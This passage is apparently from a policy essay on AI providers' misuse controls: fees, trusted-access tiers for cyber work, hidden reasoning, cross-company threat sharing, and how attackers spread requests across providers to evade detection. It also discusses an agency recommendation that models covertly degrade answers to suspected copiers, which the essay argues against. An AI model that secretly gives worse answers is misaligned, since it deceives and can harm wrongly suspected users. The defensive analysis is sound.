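A higher fee would discourage more attackers but also more honest people. Twenty dollars is an obstacle for a student in a poor country but trivial for a spy agency. Paying by card usually reveals a name, so a fee can also become an identity check. A provider could instead let anyone open an account but withhold the most sensitive help until the account has some history. This keeps ordinary use cheap, though it delays honest newcomers who urgently need that help.

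### Authorization for sensitive work

A provider can approve certain professionals for more help with sensitive work and then be stricter with everyone else. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* describes three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 models: standard safeguards, fewer obstacles for verified defenders, and a specialized model for authorized attacks such as penetration tests. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

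The theorem gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose a share $a$ of the matched benign requests for every part comes from approved users, and no attacker gets approval. The defender could then protect every task by blocking only unapproved requests, which would block $(1-a) \times 17.5\%$ of the matched benign requests. If $a$ is 80%, that is 3.5%. For the defender to stay within the 1% limit, approved users would have to make about 94% of the matched benign requests. This may be possible in a field where most people work for established companies, but it seems unlikely where many are students or hobbyists.

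The program has grown quickly. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. But *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power.

Individual applicants go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The key makes it harder to steal an approved account, which is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one.

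Some honest businesses can't use the program. OpenAI doesn't allow approved users to resell their access or build it into a product for customers, so a startup that sells automated security testing has to find another model. The ban is reasonable because OpenAI could not see who was behind a reseller's requests. Approval also doesn't entitle users to keep their work out of OpenAI's records, which may deter a firm that handles its clients' secrets.

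### Control over how people use the answers

Some measures make the answers harder to combine without blocking the requests. A provider could run code in its own sandbox and return only the results, or restrict which tools an agent may use. Returning only the results would suit an employee who wants a chart but not a developer who needs the program itself.

OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and withholds the full text. In a test it published in November, the company trained one copy of a model on full reasoning and another copy on summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally did much better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to the Chinese technology report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026). Withholding the text therefore seems to hinder people who want to copy a model. It does much less to stop someone who wants the answer, and honest users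 lose a way to check how the model reached it.

In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US security agencies recommend that AI companies take the more aggressive step of subtly altering their responses to suspected copying (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). This harms the suspect more than a refusal would, because they may not notice that the data are bad. But an honest user whom the provider wrongly suspects won't notice either, and may install a subtly worse security patch when a refusal would have let them appeal or go elsewhere. For misuse in fields where wrong answers can hurt people, an open refusal seems better.

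### Signals shared between companies

None of these measures lets a provider see what its users ask other companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies they accuse spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. The agencies recommend comparing activity across providers.

Some of the necessary arrangements exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in models, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

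The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists collections of jailbreaks among its examples of information to share, but these would do little against requests that look harmless. Details of suspicious accounts would help more, and the threat category in the forum's sharing agreement can include likely attackers and technical indicators. Sharing still can't cover a model that someone downloads and runs privately, and the forum is only now planning to bring in companies outside its membership.

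Sharing also makes mistakes more serious. If one company wrongly suspects a researcher, the researcher can normally switch to another, but a shared warning could reach all six. The forum's brief discusses intellectual property protection and compliance with competition law, but contains no procedure for people a member wrongly flags. Companies could limit the damage by treating a shared warning as a reason to review an account rather than to ban it, and by deleting warnings that their own review doesn't confirm.

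### Matching the measure to the users

Authorization looks best where most honest users have an employer or professional body that can vouch for them, as in penetration testing. The provider can then restrict a small set of dangerous parts and leave everyone else's use unchanged. Checking every user's passport would reach more attackers, but millions of people making unrelated requests would lose their anonymity.

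Neither measure works well when honest users are numerous, unaffiliated and in a hurry. Parents who ask about a drug overdose can't wait for approval, and many would rather not show a passport. For requests like theirs, a provider may have to answer and accept that an attacker could occasionally use the same information.
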